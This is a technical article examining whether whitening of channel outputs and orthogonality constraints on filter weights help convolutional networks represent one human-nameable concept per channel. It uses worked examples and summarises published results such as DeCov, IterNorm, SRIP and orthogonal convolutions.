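# Whitening and Orthogonality Constraints on Convolutional Filters as a Way to Separate Learned Concepts

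## Filters, channels and the hope of one concept per channel

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. It passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer slides small arrays of learned weights, called filters, over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one output map, called a channel, with high values where the input matches the filter. People trying to understand a trained network would like each channel to stand for one concept, a property that people can name and recognise in images, such as "airplane" or "striped". But often a single channel responds to several unrelated concepts, or the network spreads a single concept over many channels.

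Two kinds of constraint might reduce this mixing. Whitening transforms a layer's outputs so that no two channels are correlated. Orthogonality constraints keep the weights of different filters from resembling each other. Most early work on both had other aims. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, whitened channels to speed up training and improve accuracy on new images. Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, imposed orthogonality to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but worse on others. A network can improve in all these ways without its channels becoming easier to interpret, so the claim that these constraints separate concepts needs its own argument and evidence.

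### One small layer

Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels and a layer with three filters of 2 × 2 weights. Written out row by row, the weights are:

- A = (1, −1, 1, −1), the left column minus the right;
- B = (1, 1, −1, −1), the top row minus the bottom;
- C = (1, 0, 0, −1), the top-left pixel minus the bottom-right.

To apply a filter, the layer places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the four products. A 2 × 2 filter fits into the image at nine positions, so each channel is a 3 × 3 map. If the left half of the image is white (1) and the right half is black (0), channel A is 2 down its middle column, where the edge lies, and 0 elsewhere. Channel B is 0 throughout, and channel C is 1 down its middle column.

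Stacking the flattened filters as rows gives a matrix K, here with three rows and four columns. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) write the layer as Y = KX̃, where each column of X̃ is one flattened patch of the input and each row of Y is one flattened channel. Real layers work the same way on a larger scale. Their filters extend through all the channels of the layer below, and several layers of VGG-16, a standard image network, have 512 filters each.

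Ranking images by a channel requires reducing each image's map to one number, the activation score. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried four scores: the mean of the map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block. For channel A above, the mean is 0.67 and the maximum is 2. They chose the pooled mean because it captured both simple and complex concepts well. They also found that different scores often made the same channel appear to pick out different characteristics.

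The outputs of all the channels at one location can serve as coordinates. At the edge in the example, they are (2, 0, 1). These coordinates define a point in the layer's latent space, where each axis is one channel. Hoping for one concept per channel therefore means hoping for one concept per axis.

### Outputs and weights

Whitening and orthogonality constraints act on different objects, and the difference is easy to lose. Whitening concerns the outputs. For channels i and j, with values zᵢ and zⱼ and means μᵢ and μⱼ, the covariance is

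Σᵢⱼ = average of (zᵢ − μᵢ)(zⱼ − μⱼ),

with the average running over all images and locations. It is positive when the two channels tend to rise above their means together. When i and j are the same channel it is the variance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

Orthogonality constraints apply to the filters. The inner product of two filters is the sum of the products of their matching weights. For A and B it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. For A and C it is 2, and dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. C is half the sum of A and B, so its channel is always the average of the other two and adds no information to them.

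Orthogonal filters can still have correlated outputs. Suppose every patch the layer receives has a single bright pixel, either at the top left or at the bottom right. Filters A and B both output 1 when the pixel is at the top left and −1 when it is at the bottom right, so their outputs are perfectly correlated. Adding equal numbers of patches with the bright pixel in the other two corners reduces the correlation to zero without changing any weights. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe normalising activations as dependent on the data and normalising weights as independent of it.

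Most networks already contain a step that goes part of the way to whitening. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, takes each channel separately and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over every location of every image in the current batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow. Ioffe and Szegedy considered whitening all the channels jointly and decided against it: the computation is costly, and a batch often holds fewer examples than the layer has channels, which leaves a covariance matrix that has no inverse.

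The standardised channels remain correlated. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation does not change the correlation between two channels, so a correlation of 0.9 before the step is still 0.9 after it. Huang and colleagues point out that, in two dimensions, points close to the line y = x stay close to it. Chen and colleagues explain that this could matter for concepts because images of two unrelated concepts in such an elongated cloud can lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. Anyone comparing directions would then mistake them for one concept.

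### Four conditions that go by one name

Researchers who try to "disentangle" a layer may mean any of four conditions, which differ in what is needed to detect them.

| Condition | What one compares | Needs images | Needs named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated channel outputs | The values of two channels over many images | Yes | No |
| Similar filter weights | Two rows of K | No | No |
| Several concepts in one channel | One channel with images of different concepts | Yes | Yes |
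| One concept spread over many channels | All channels with images of one concept | Yes | Yes |

Correlated outputs and similar weights are both common. *RePr* (2018), a paper on improving training by dropping overlapping filters, describes most filter activations in VGG-16 as highly correlated. Wang and colleagues compared filters pairwise in ResNet-34 and found that they resemble each other more in deeper layers.

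A channel that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give the example of channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to pictures of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Information about one concept could also be spread over many channels, or "scattered throughout the network", as Chen and colleagues put it.

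Papers use "entanglement" more loosely than the table suggests. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, define "filter-class entanglement" as a many-to-many correspondence between filters and classes, which covers both polysemantic channels and scattered concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, call two concepts entangled when their directions in latent space have a high cosine similarity. This happens with "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity portraits, where both occur mostly in pictures of men. A claim that a method "reduces entanglement" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity decreased.

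Much of the appeal of whitening and orthogonality is that a training procedure can compute correlations and inner products without concept labels, as the last column of the table shows. Reducing them also takes little compute. The hope is that this will also reduce what people care about, which the two lower rows describe.

### Does one filter encode one concept?

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured those two conditions directly by testing whether a single filter encodes a concept fully, without relying on other filters, and exclusively, without encoding other concepts. They mainly studied AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. They probed it with BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

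In one test, they tried to locate a concept within an image. For each filter, they marked the places where its output was in its top 0.5 percent, then measured how much the marked area overlapped with the area labeled with the concept, such as "dog", in BRODEN. They chose the best filter for each concept on one set of images and scored it on another. For comparison, they learned a weighted sum of all the filters in the layer for each concept. In a second test, they checked only whether the concept was present anywhere in the image.

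At locating concepts, the weighted sum matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6 percent of concepts in the first layer and 75.7 percent in the fifth. At detecting their presence the figures were 87.8 and 88.1 percent. These percentages are less impressive than they look. A single filter is just a weighted sum in which all the other weights are zero, so the sum ought to win whenever there are enough examples to learn from. (Where it lost, there often were not: of the 133 failures in the fifth-layer presence test, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training examples.)

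The number of filters a concept needs is better evidence. When Fong and Vedaldi restricted the sum to the most heavily weighted fifth-layer filters, presence detection stopped improving at around 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Locating a concept took about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Even for a concept as simple as a colour, combining filters improved results by up to a factor of four. Most concepts in AlexNet were therefore spread over many channels.

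Their evidence on exclusivity is harder to interpret. They counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. Around 15 percent of first-layer filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the location test and at least 30 in the presence test, while a substantial share of filters in most layers were never the best choice for any concept. But some sharing was unavoidable, because there were 10.7 concepts per first-layer filter in the location test and 18.6 in the presence test. A filter shared by several labels may also detect a single concept. Filter 66 in the fifth layer was the best choice for "sheep", "horse" and "cow", and it appeared to respond to the torso of a grazing animal, which is arguably one concept that BRODEN has no label for.

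Hesse and colleagues later found a way to tell these cases apart. If a channel detects one thing that two classes share, the same channels in the preceding layer should drive it for both. For the clock-and-cauliflower channel, the two driving patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the cut-off of 0.5 that they had set. As a more convincing check, they split every channel below the cut-off in two, dividing its incoming weights according to which class each weight served. The results showed that those channels had combined two separable sets of inputs. One of the new channels averaged 114 percent of the original activation on images of its own class and −9 percent on images of the other, while its partner averaged 125 and −21 percent.

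The problem persists in newer kinds of network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) says that units responding to several unrelated concepts are common, and shows examples from DINOv2, a vision model built on the transformer architecture instead of convolutions.

### The argument for the constraints

The reasoning that leads from decorrelated outputs or orthogonal weights to readable channels needs four premises.

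1. **Mixed concepts show up as correlated outputs or similar weights.** This is plausible for scattered concepts: if two channels both carry part of "airplane", they should tend to rise together. It is much less obvious for polysemantic channels. A channel could respond to clocks and cauliflowers while having no correlation with any other channel in its layer. Correlation also has harmless causes. Two perfectly clean channels for "beard" and "necktie" would be correlated simply because the photographs are.

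2. **Removing the correlation or the similarity makes channels carry different information.** Wang and colleagues state that the responses of orthogonal filters are much less redundant, and *RePr* uses the orthogonality of weights as a surrogate for that of the features. Filters A and B above show how the surrogate can fail, since whether their outputs are correlated depends on the images. Whitening deals with the outputs themselves, but correlation registers only straight-line relations. If one channel is the square of another, the two can have zero correlation even though the one completely determines the other.

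3. **Channels with different information carry one recognisable concept each.** This is the longest step, because nothing obliges different information to be information that people have a word for. Bağcı and colleagues offer a partial test. Among the methods they ran on DINOv2 was principal component analysis, which re-expresses a layer's outputs along uncorrelated directions. The images that most activated each direction were slightly less alike than those for the original units (a coherence score of 33.0 against 36.2). On the other hand, a single concept predicted the activations better (14.5 against 10.5), and a panel of vision-language models ranked the directions fifth of twelve methods and the original units ninth. Bağcı and colleagues list the method as not giving effective disentanglement. Their own figures are more mixed than that, though they come from a transformer, from a transformation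 applied after training, and from a quarter as many directions as there were units.

4. **The images that activate a channel most reveal its concept.** Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to assign one axis of an 18-layer network to "airplane". At the sixteenth layer the ten highest-scoring images all showed airplanes. At the second layer they generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background, so the images were informative but the label was wrong. Fong and Vedaldi raise a different worry, about everything below the top ten. For many images that did contain a dog, the best single "dog" filter in AlexNet marked no part of the dog at all.

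## How whitening removes correlation between channels

Whitening replaces the channels of a layer with weighted sums of those channels. The weights are such that each new channel has variance one and no two are correlated. If z holds the outputs of all the channels at one image location and μ holds their means, the whitened outputs are

ẑ = W(z − μ),

where W is a square matrix with one row of weights for each new channel. Multiplying by W changes the covariance matrix from Σ to WΣWᵀ, so W has to satisfy WΣWᵀ = I. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rearranging gives WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, the condition from which Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, start. Infinitely many matrices satisfy it, because rotating white outputs leaves them white.

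Suppose again that every patch contains a single bright pixel, and consider filters A (left minus right) and B (top minus bottom) from the small layer above. In 90 percent of patches, the pixel is at the top left, where A and B output (1, 1), or at the bottom right, where they output (−1, −1). In the other 10 percent, it is at the top right, where they output (−1, 1), or at the bottom left, where they output (1, −1). The two positions in each group are equally likely, so both channels have mean zero and variance one. The product of the outputs is 1 in 90 percent of patches and −1 in 10 percent, so their covariance is 0.8, and Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

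The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions in which the outputs vary most and least, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The variance is 1.8 along (1, 1), where both channels rise together, and 0.2 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Whitening makes both variances equal to one by dividing the outputs by √1.8 ≈ 1.34 along the first direction and by √0.2 ≈ 0.45 along the second. This moves a patch at (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and a patch at (1, −1) to (2.24, −2.24).

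Zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) does this and nothing more. With the eigenvectors as the columns of U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, its matrix is W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which here has the rows (1.49, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.49). To check the result, first multiply W by Σ, which gives the rows (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives

- on the diagonal, 0.894 × 1.491 − 0.447 × 0.745 = 1.333 − 0.333 = 1;
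- off the diagonal, −0.894 × 0.745 + 0.447 × 1.491 = −0.667 + 0.667 = 0.

Two other solutions are common. Principal component analysis (PCA) whitening leaves out the final multiplication by U, so its new channels are the eigenvector directions. Cholesky whitening takes the channels in order, keeping the first and subtracting from each later channel the part that can be predicted from the earlier ones. All three methods produce white outputs, but they differ in how the new channels relate to the old ones.

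| Method | Rows of W | Correlation of new channel 1 with A and B | Correlation of new channel 2 with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | (1.49, −0.75), (−0.75, 1.49) | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| PCA | (0.53, 0.53), (1.58, −1.58) | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.32, −0.32 |
| Cholesky | (1, 0), (−1.33, 1.67) | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.6 |

Kessy and colleagues proved that ZCA minimises the total squared distance between the original and whitened variables. They also tried the methods on a data set of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. After ZCA, each whitened variable had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with the measurement it replaced. After PCA whitening, the correlations for the third and fourth variables were only 0.01 and 0.15. Kessy and colleagues therefore recommend ZCA-type whitening, applied to standardised variables, when the variables need to keep their meaning.

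Because ZCA keeps channels close to the originals, it can also preserve polysemantic ones. A channel that mostly detected wheels will probably still do so after ZCA, but a channel that detected both clocks and cauliflowers will probably still detect both if it had little correlation with the rest of its layer. If the covariance matrix Σ is already the identity, the whitening matrix W is too, and every polysemantic channel stays the same.

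### Every location is a sample

The output of a convolutional layer for one batch has four dimensions: the height h and width w of the maps, the d channels and the m images. In their 2018 work on whitening inside networks, Huang and colleagues treated every location in every image as a separate sample, as batch normalisation does. They unrolled the output into a matrix with d rows and h × w × m columns, whitened it and folded it back. With maps of 14 × 14 and 256 images, this gives 50,176 samples, but the effective number is smaller because neighbouring locations are similar.

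Unrolling also limits what whitening can remove, because it compares channels only at the same location. For example, suppose a channel's map has two locations, each independently 1 or −1, and a second channel always has the same two values in the opposite order. The channels have zero correlation when compared location by location, so whitening does not change them. But their maps have the same mean in every image, so ranking images by mean activation gives the same order for both channels. Real pairs would be less extreme, but channels for "wing" and "sky" could easily peak at different places in the same photographs. Anyone who reads channels from whole images should therefore also measure the correlation of the activation scores.

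### Whitening as a change of filters

During training, μ and W come from each batch. Afterwards they are constants, usually running averages over many batches. Since the convolution itself is Y = KX̃, the two steps then collapse into one:

W(KX̃ − μ) = (WK)X̃ − Wμ,

with μ subtracted from every column. The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution whose filters are the rows of WK, plus a constant for each channel. Whitening the outputs of a convolution is thus the same as replacing its filters with weighted sums of them.

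In the example, ZCA replaces A with 1.49A − 0.75B = (0.75, −2.24, 2.24, −0.75) and B with (0.75, 2.24, −2.24, −0.75). A output 1 for a bright pixel at either the top left or the bottom left. Its replacement outputs 0.75 for the top-left pixel, which is common, and 2.24 for the bottom-left pixel, which is rare. Whitening has changed which patches activate the channel most, favouring those that break the usual correlation.

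Whitening has also made the filters less orthogonal. A and B had an inner product of zero, but their replacements have a cosine similarity of −0.8. If the rows of K are orthonormal, the inner products of the new filters are the entries of WWᵀ, which is the identity only if the outputs were already white. A layer can still have both orthogonal filters and uncorrelated outputs, for instance if its filters lie along the eigenvectors of the covariance of its input patches.

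Whitening fails when filter C, the average of A and B, is included. One direction in the latent space then has no variance, so Σ has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. In practice, people add a small constant ε to the diagonal of Σ. This makes Σ invertible, but that direction still has no variance after whitening, because C adds no information to A and B and rescaling can't create any.

### From a penalty to a layer

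The first of three influential methods did not compute W at all. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, had noticed that two known remedies for overfitting, more training data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), also lowered the covariance between units. To find out whether lowering the covariance directly would help, they added a penalty called DeCov to the training objective:

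DeCov = ½(‖Σ‖² − ‖diag Σ‖²).

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries, and diag Σ is the diagonal of Σ, which holds the variances. The remainder is the sum of the squared covariances of every pair of different units. For A and B it is 0.8² = 0.64.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, DeCov raised test accuracy from 75.2 to 79.7 percent and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 24.8 to 9.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it raised the test accuracy of a fully convolutional network only from 58.7 to 58.9 percent, but cut the gap from 13.0 to 9.5 points.

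Another experiment by Cogswell and colleagues bears more directly on separating concepts. They trained a network to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, while in the test images the two were unrelated. DeCov raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.8 to 98.0 percent and on the left from 97.9 to 98.7 percent, seemingly because the network relied less on the false association. They did not examine whether any single unit came to represent the left or the right digit alone.

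A low DeCov penalty does not prove that correlations are low, because the penalty also falls when the outputs shrink. Halving every output divides DeCov by sixteen but leaves all the correlations unchanged, and Cogswell and colleagues point out that the penalty reaches its minimum when all the weights are zero. However, they also found that penalising large weights without DeCov brought almost no improvement on CIFAR-10, so shrinkage alone does not explain the gain in accuracy.

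Decorrelated batch normalisation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2018, closes this loophole by making whitening a step in the network. It computes μ, Σ and W for each batch, and training accounts for how W depends on the weights. Their first attempt used PCA whitening, and a four-layer network for handwritten digits did about as well as random guessing.

"Decorrelated Batch Normalization" attributes the failure of PCA whitening to stochastic axis swapping. PCA whitening orders its new channels by eigenvalue, and the order can change from batch to batch. Suppose A and B each have variance 1, and their correlation in one batch is 0.05. The direction (1, 1) then has the larger eigenvalue, 1.05, and a patch with outputs (1, 1) gets the whitened coordinates (1.38, 0). If the correlation in the next batch is −0.05, the same direction has the smaller eigenvalue, 0.95, so the same patch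 gets (0, 1.45) and the next layer's inputs are swapped. ZCA whitening rotates the result back to the original axes, which gives the patch (0.98, 0.98) in the first batch and (1.03, 1.03) in the second. The network trained faster with ZCA whitening than without whitening.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, later measured this instability by whitening the same example in many different batches and recording how much its output varied. Of the three methods, PCA whitening varied most and ZCA least. Larger batches hardly reduced the variation with PCA. In one test, they whitened only the first normalisation layer of an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. With PCA, accuracy fell from 70.3 to 59.9 percent when they averaged the whitening matrices of all the batches for use after training. When they instead averaged the covariance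 matrices and computed W once at the end, accuracy was 70.0 percent. Much of the drop to 59.9 percent probably came from averaging matrices whose rows had changed places. Such swaps would also prevent anyone from reliably naming the channels, since an axis could represent one concept in one batch and another in the next. PCA whitening does not have this problem when it is computed once, on a fixed set of images, for a finished network.

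Ioffe and Szegedy had already identified small batches as an obstacle to whitening. Huang and colleagues addressed this by dividing the channels into groups, typically of 16, and whitening each group separately. This leaves most correlations in place, because it decorrelates only channels in the same group. In a layer with 512 channels, groups of 16 include only 3,840 of the 130,816 pairs of channels, or about 3 percent.

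Even within a group, the outputs are white only immediately after the whitening step, which usually comes between the convolution and the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity is most often a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. After a ReLU, the two whitened channels of the running example are correlated again, at 0.17. These limits matter little for accuracy, which the method was meant to improve. With a single whitening step near the input, the error of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.2 to 6.5 percent, and that of a 50-layer network on ImageNet fell from 24.9 to 24.3 percent.

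Computing eigenvectors for every batch is slow on graphics processors and sometimes fails to converge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoided it with a method called IterNorm. It divides Σ by its trace (the sum of its diagonal) to get Σ_N, starts from P₀ = I and repeats

Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N).

This is Newton's iteration, a standard method for solving equations by repeated correction. With each pass, P gets closer to the inverse square root of Σ_N. Dividing the final P by the square root of the trace approximates the ZCA matrix. For A and B, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.65 after one pass, then to 0.42, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.003 over the next four.

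Two channels are easier to whiten than a wide layer, however. Each pass stretches a direction by a factor of at most 1.5, so directions with little variance need more passes to reach the intended variance of one. In a wide layer, a direction that holds a thousandth of the total variance would have a variance of only about 0.06 after five passes. IterNorm with the recommended five passes therefore whitens only partially.

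Huang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because directions with little variance may contain mostly noise, which full whitening would amplify. Their accuracy results support this view. Seven passes gave clearly worse test results than five. On CIFAR-10, IterNorm's test error was 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than batch normalisation's, depending on the training settings, and it beat decorrelated batch normalisation in every comparison. With 64 channels, IterNorm took 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.9 for decorrelated batch normalisation. After training it adds no computation, because it can merge into the neighbouring convolution, as WK does.

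Experiments from 2020 support the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues whitened about half the normalisation layers of the 18-layer network, full Cholesky whitening within groups lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 70.3 to at most 68.6 percent, while IterNorm raised it to 71.6. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) still described IterNorm as the state of the art. The most successful whitening method for training thus deliberately leaves some correlation between channels. This matters for interpretability because concept whitening, which aligns axes with labelled concepts, uses IterNorm's whitening step.

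All three methods were designed to speed up training, reduce overfitting or both, and their developers did not test whether people could name what a channel detects. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use whitening to align a latent space with concepts.

More recently, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) used whitening to improve interpretability. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, they applied PCA whitening to a network's outputs before training a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rebuild each output from a small number of features. Whitening improved several measures of interpretability, including how well the features separated, but made the rebuilt outputs slightly less accurate. These features belong to the autoencoder, so the result does not show that the whitened directions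 themselves become readable.

### Uncorrelated channels can share information

Whitening guarantees that no weighted sum of the other channels predicts a channel better than its own mean does. A nonlinear function of the other channels may still predict it, as in the earlier example of a channel and its square. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the second premise of the argument for these constraints, which is that uncorrelated channels carry different information.

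Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The covariance of x and x² is the mean of x³ minus the product of the means of x and x², which is 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0. The covariance is also zero for any other x whose distribution is symmetric about zero, because the positive and negative values of x³ cancel. An image network could well contain such a pair of channels. One might be positive at edges that are bright on the left and negative at edges that are bright on the right, while the other responds to both kinds. Whitening would rescale the two channels and keep them both.

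Two channels are independent if knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Uncorrelated channels are independent if their outputs jointly follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, but whitening does not make them Gaussian. Cogswell and colleagues, aware of the difference, describe covariance as a measure of linear redundancy and mention a stricter goal that Schmidhuber set in 1992, that no unit should be predictable from all the others in its layer. Independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, also aims at independence. Many versions of it whiten the data first, then search for the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible.

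Whitening can even make channels more dependent, as A and B show. Before whitening, when A outputs 1, B outputs 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. After ZCA, the first channel has four possible values, one for each position of the bright pixel, and each channel determines the other. For example, if the first is 0.75, so is the second, and if the first is 2.24, the second is −2.24. The correlation has fallen from 0.8 to zero, but the information the channels share has risen from 0.53 to 1.47 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The example is contrived, and real outputs are continuous and noisy, but it refutes the premise as a general rule.

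## How orthogonality constraints keep filter weights apart

Unlike whitening, an orthogonality constraint needs no images, only the filters. With the flattened filters as the rows of K, the matrix KKᵀ lists their inner products. Entry (i, j) belongs to filters i and j, and the diagonal holds the squared lengths. For orthonormal filters KKᵀ is the identity matrix, so the standard penalty is the squared distance from it:

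L = ‖KKᵀ − I‖².

Training then minimises the network's ordinary loss plus λL, where the constant λ sets how much orthogonality counts.

Filters A, B and C from the small layer are each scaled to length one. A and B have an inner product of zero, but each has an inner product of 0.71 with C. The inner products of A with C and B with C each appear twice in the matrix, and 0.71² is 0.5, so L = 4 × 0.5 = 2, compared with zero if C is left out.

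Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, call this penalty soft orthogonality. It is soft because training can give up some orthogonality for accuracy, so the filters usually end up only nearly orthogonal.

### Which similarities count

L treats a filter and its negative as badly as two copies of the same filter, because squaring removes the sign. Rodríguez and colleagues argued that this is a mistake. Their method, OrthoReg, uses cosine similarities, so the lengths of the filters do not matter, and gives each pair a penalty of

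log(1 + e^(10(cos − 1))).

That is 0.69 for identical filters, 0.05 for A and C, and practically zero for filters that are orthogonal or point in opposite directions. The choice also suits the search for concepts, because after a ReLU, filter A responds to edges that are bright on the left and −A to edges that are bright on the right, which most people would count as different concepts.

OrthoReg cut the error of a small network on handwritten digits from 1.74 to 1.45 percent, and that of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.55 to 6.29 percent. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that it adds about half a percent to the 110-layer network's computation, while DeCov would multiply that computation by more than 5,000.

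Bansal and colleagues penalised the worst case instead of the sum. Their most successful penalty, SRIP ("spectral restricted isometry property"), is the largest absolute eigenvalue of KKᵀ − I. It measures how much the squared length of a weighted sum of filters can differ from the value that orthonormal filters would give. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error of a wide residual network fell from 20.50 to 18.19 percent with SRIP and to 18.56 percent with L.

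Most of SRIP's reported gain on ImageNet probably reflects a weak baseline. The reported top-5 error of a 34-layer ResNet, which is the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 9.84 percent without SRIP to 8.32 percent with it. But Wang and colleagues later reported 8.58 percent for the same architecture without any penalty.

The training schedule matters more for interpretability. Bansal and colleagues found that their penalties helped early in training but sometimes did slight harm near the end. They therefore lowered the penalty weight λ in steps and set it to zero after 120 passes through the training images, out of 200 or 300 on the CIFAR data. They used orthogonality as an aid to training, and the finished filters may have lost some of it during the last 80 or more passes without the penalty.

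### Hard constraints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Orthogonal Weight Normalization*, kept the filters orthonormal at every training step. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix V of the same shape as K. After subtracting from each row of V its mean, the network computes

K = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V,

which makes KKᵀ the identity as long as no row of V is a weighted sum of the others. This is the ZCA formula with filters in place of outputs, and it likewise changes the originals as little as possible. Given two filters of equal length that are 45 degrees apart, it turns each outwards by 22.5 degrees. A version modelled on PCA whitening was unstable in training, much as PCA whitening itself is.

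This constraint lowered the CIFAR-100 error of a plain network of about eight layers from 36.0 to 32.6 percent. For a wide residual network, Huang and colleagues report a drop from 20.04 to 18.61 percent, but their table also lists 18.85 percent for an updated version of the unconstrained network, so the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The constraint also lengthened each training step from 1.1 to 3.12 seconds. Since SRIP reached 18.19 percent on a similar network with almost no extra computation, accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer a hard constraint.

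### How many filters can be orthogonal

The number of mutually orthogonal filters in a layer cannot exceed the number of weights in each filter. A 1 × 1 filter on 64 input channels has 64 weights. If a layer has 256 such filters, as some layers of a ResNet-50 do, at most 64 of them can be orthogonal to each other. The rank of KKᵀ is at most 64, so L cannot fall below 256 − 64 = 192.

Huang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the filters into groups and making each group orthonormal. With four groups of 64, the constraint would apply to only about a quarter of all filter pairs, and one group could still be a copy of another.

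Near-orthogonality is still possible. If the 256 filters spread as evenly as they can through the 64 dimensions, their typical (root-mean-square) cosine similarity is 0.108. But random directions already achieve 0.125, so even perfect optimisation would improve little on chance in such a layer. In practice, Rodríguez and colleagues found that their penalty separated filters less in layers with fewer inputs than outputs.

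### From orthogonal filters to orthogonal convolutions

KKᵀ compares filters as if they were all applied to the same patch, but a convolution slides them across overlapping patches. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang et al.) accounts for these overlaps.

The formula Y = KX̃ makes the problem hard to see, because building X̃ already copies most pixels into several columns. Wang and colleagues instead flatten the image into a vector x and write the layer as y = Tx. Each row of the matrix T holds one filter at one position, with zeros for pixels outside the patch. For filters A and B on a 4 × 4 image, T has 18 rows (two filters at nine positions) and 16 columns. T is doubly block-Toeplitz, meaning that the same weights recur in shifted positions, both within its blocks and from block to block.

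The first two rows for filter A cover the top two lines of the image, with zeros below:

- A in the top-left corner: (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0);
- A one pixel to the right: (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0).

A and its shifted copy have an inner product of −2, so they are not orthogonal. A and B are orthogonal on the same patch, but their inner product is −1 when B sits one pixel to the right of A and one pixel lower. Orthogonal filters therefore do not guarantee an orthogonal convolution.

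As a result, the layer stretches some images and shrinks others. If A is scaled to length one, an image whose columns alternate between 1 and −1 produces an output 1.5 times as long as the input, while a uniformly grey image produces an output of zero. Wang and colleagues describe typical layers that scale some inputs by 2 and others by 0.1. These factors multiply over many layers, and the gradients that guide training can explode or vanish.

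Their remedy is to require the following of every pair of filters, including each filter paired with itself, at every offset where the patches overlap:

- the inner product is 1 for a filter and itself at zero offset;
- it is 0 in every other case.

With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, there are 5 × 5 = 25 such offsets. Kernel orthogonality, the condition KKᵀ = I, constrains only the central one, so it is necessary but not sufficient for the convolution to be orthogonal. The two conditions coincide when the filter moves by its own width at each step, because the patches then never overlap. Wang and colleagues compute all the inner products at once by convolving the filters with each other. Their penalty is the sum of squared deviations from the required values, and the computation it requires does not depend on the size of the images.

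This condition allows fewer filters than kernel orthogonality does. On 64 input channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 576 weights, so up to 576 filters can satisfy KKᵀ = I. But when the filters move one pixel at a time, at most 64 can stay orthogonal at every offset, one per input channel. With more filters than that, T has more rows than columns, so only its columns can all be orthonormal. Wang and colleagues show that the row and column penalties differ only by a constant, so one formula covers both cases. The cases still differ for separating concepts. A column of T holds every output channel's response to a single input value. Orthonormal columns preserve the length of the input but still allow filters to resemble each other.

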